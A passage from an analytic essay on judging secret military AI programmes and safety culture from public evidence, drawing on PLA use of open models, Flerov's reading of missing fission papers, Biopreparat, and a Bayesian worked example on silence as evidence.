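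Because DeepSeek and Qwen have open weights, the PLA can use them without their developers' help. PLA researchers have also built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama and used GPT-3.5, which does not prove that Meta or OpenAI works for the Chinese military. A tender that names DeepSeek shows that the PLA wants to use the model, but showing a link with the company would take evidence such as a contract with DeepSeek or its engineers being sent to adapt the model.

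The strongest public allegation of direct contact concerns Zhipu. Two Republican-led House committees, including Homeland Security, reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees also produced a classified annex, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence is public.

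*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) argues that the details hardly matter, because no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Communist Party. China's 2017 intelligence law does require organisations to assist intelligence work. This requirement makes future cooperation more likely than it would be in a country where companies can sue the government, but it doesn't show that officials have asked a particular company for anything. Remler also concedes that practical difficulties slow military adoption.

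Military work is weak evidence about safety culture. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their military work, but an army may demand more reliable software than a consumer. It matters more whether a developer keeps its own limits when a powerful customer objects.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, and he wanted to see how Western scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

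He was right, and he had good grounds. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, he knew who worked on it, and they had all stopped publishing at about the same time. A physicist who had noticed only that the US Army published nothing about uranium would have learned very little.

Flerov was also somewhat lucky. American physicists began to withhold fission papers in 1940, mainly to keep the results from Germany, when their own government's uranium research was still tiny and there was no large bomb project to hide. Many physicists had also moved to radar, which would have reduced the number of fission papers anyway. Flerov couldn't work out from the missing papers how far the work had got. Soviet spies had obtained British documents on the bomb in 1941, and these probably did more than his letter to persuade Stalin.

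### Biopreparat and the published research

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that developed vaccines and medicines for civilians and published some of this work. From the 1970s it was also the centre of a huge biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union ran after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The same laboratories, fermenters and microbiologists could serve both purposes, so a visitor might see only what a vaccine maker would also have.

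Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought.

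Open publication was useful cover for Biopreparat because a purely civilian institute would also have published. An analyst who counted its papers would have measured its civilian work accurately but learned almost nothing about its secret weapons work. In any country, counting an AI laboratory's safety papers likewise measures its open research but shows almost nothing about its work under classified contracts.

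A secret frontier AI programme would need many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to hide than a laboratory. The known PLA requests are for far fewer chips. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, enough to run a large model but far too few to train a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, build the country's best models. But a data centre that trains a military model looks much like one that trains a chatbot, so either government could hide a programme inside a company's ordinary operations.

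### How much silence proves

Silence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Probability theory expresses this with odds:

odds after the silence = odds before × (probability of silence if there is a secret programme ÷ probability of silence if there isn't)

If silence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however complete the silence is.

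Suppose a dozen researchers who often publish on AI agents all stop publishing on them within a few months. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a silence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They joined a secret state programme | 10% | 80% | 8% | 35% |
| They joined a company that restricts publication | 30% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
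| Something else, such as a change of subject | 60% | 5% | 3% | 13% |

The product in each row is the first two numbers multiplied together. The three products add up to 23%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Given the silence, a secret programme is three and a half times as likely as before, but an ordinary company with strict rules is still more likely.

If companies became more secretive and the 40% rose to 80%, the probability of a state programme would be only 23%. Flerov's method therefore works less well in AI as commercial laboratories publish less. If the dozen researchers had never published on agents, their silence would be nearly certain under every explanation, and the probability of a secret programme would stay close to 10%.

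A military would probably keep its safety test results secret whether or not it was careful. Silence from the PLA, the Pentagon or the Russian defence ministry is therefore almost no evidence of carelessness. Silence from a commercial developer is stronger evidence, at least where careful competitors normally publish.

Hegseth's memo is better evidence than any of these gaps in disclosure, because a department that prioritized testing would be unlikely to list it among the things to eliminate. The memo should lower an observer's estimate of how carefully the Pentagon tests AI. But a similar Chinese or Russian order would probably be secret, so the lack of a published one is only very weak evidence that those countries' armed forces are more careful.
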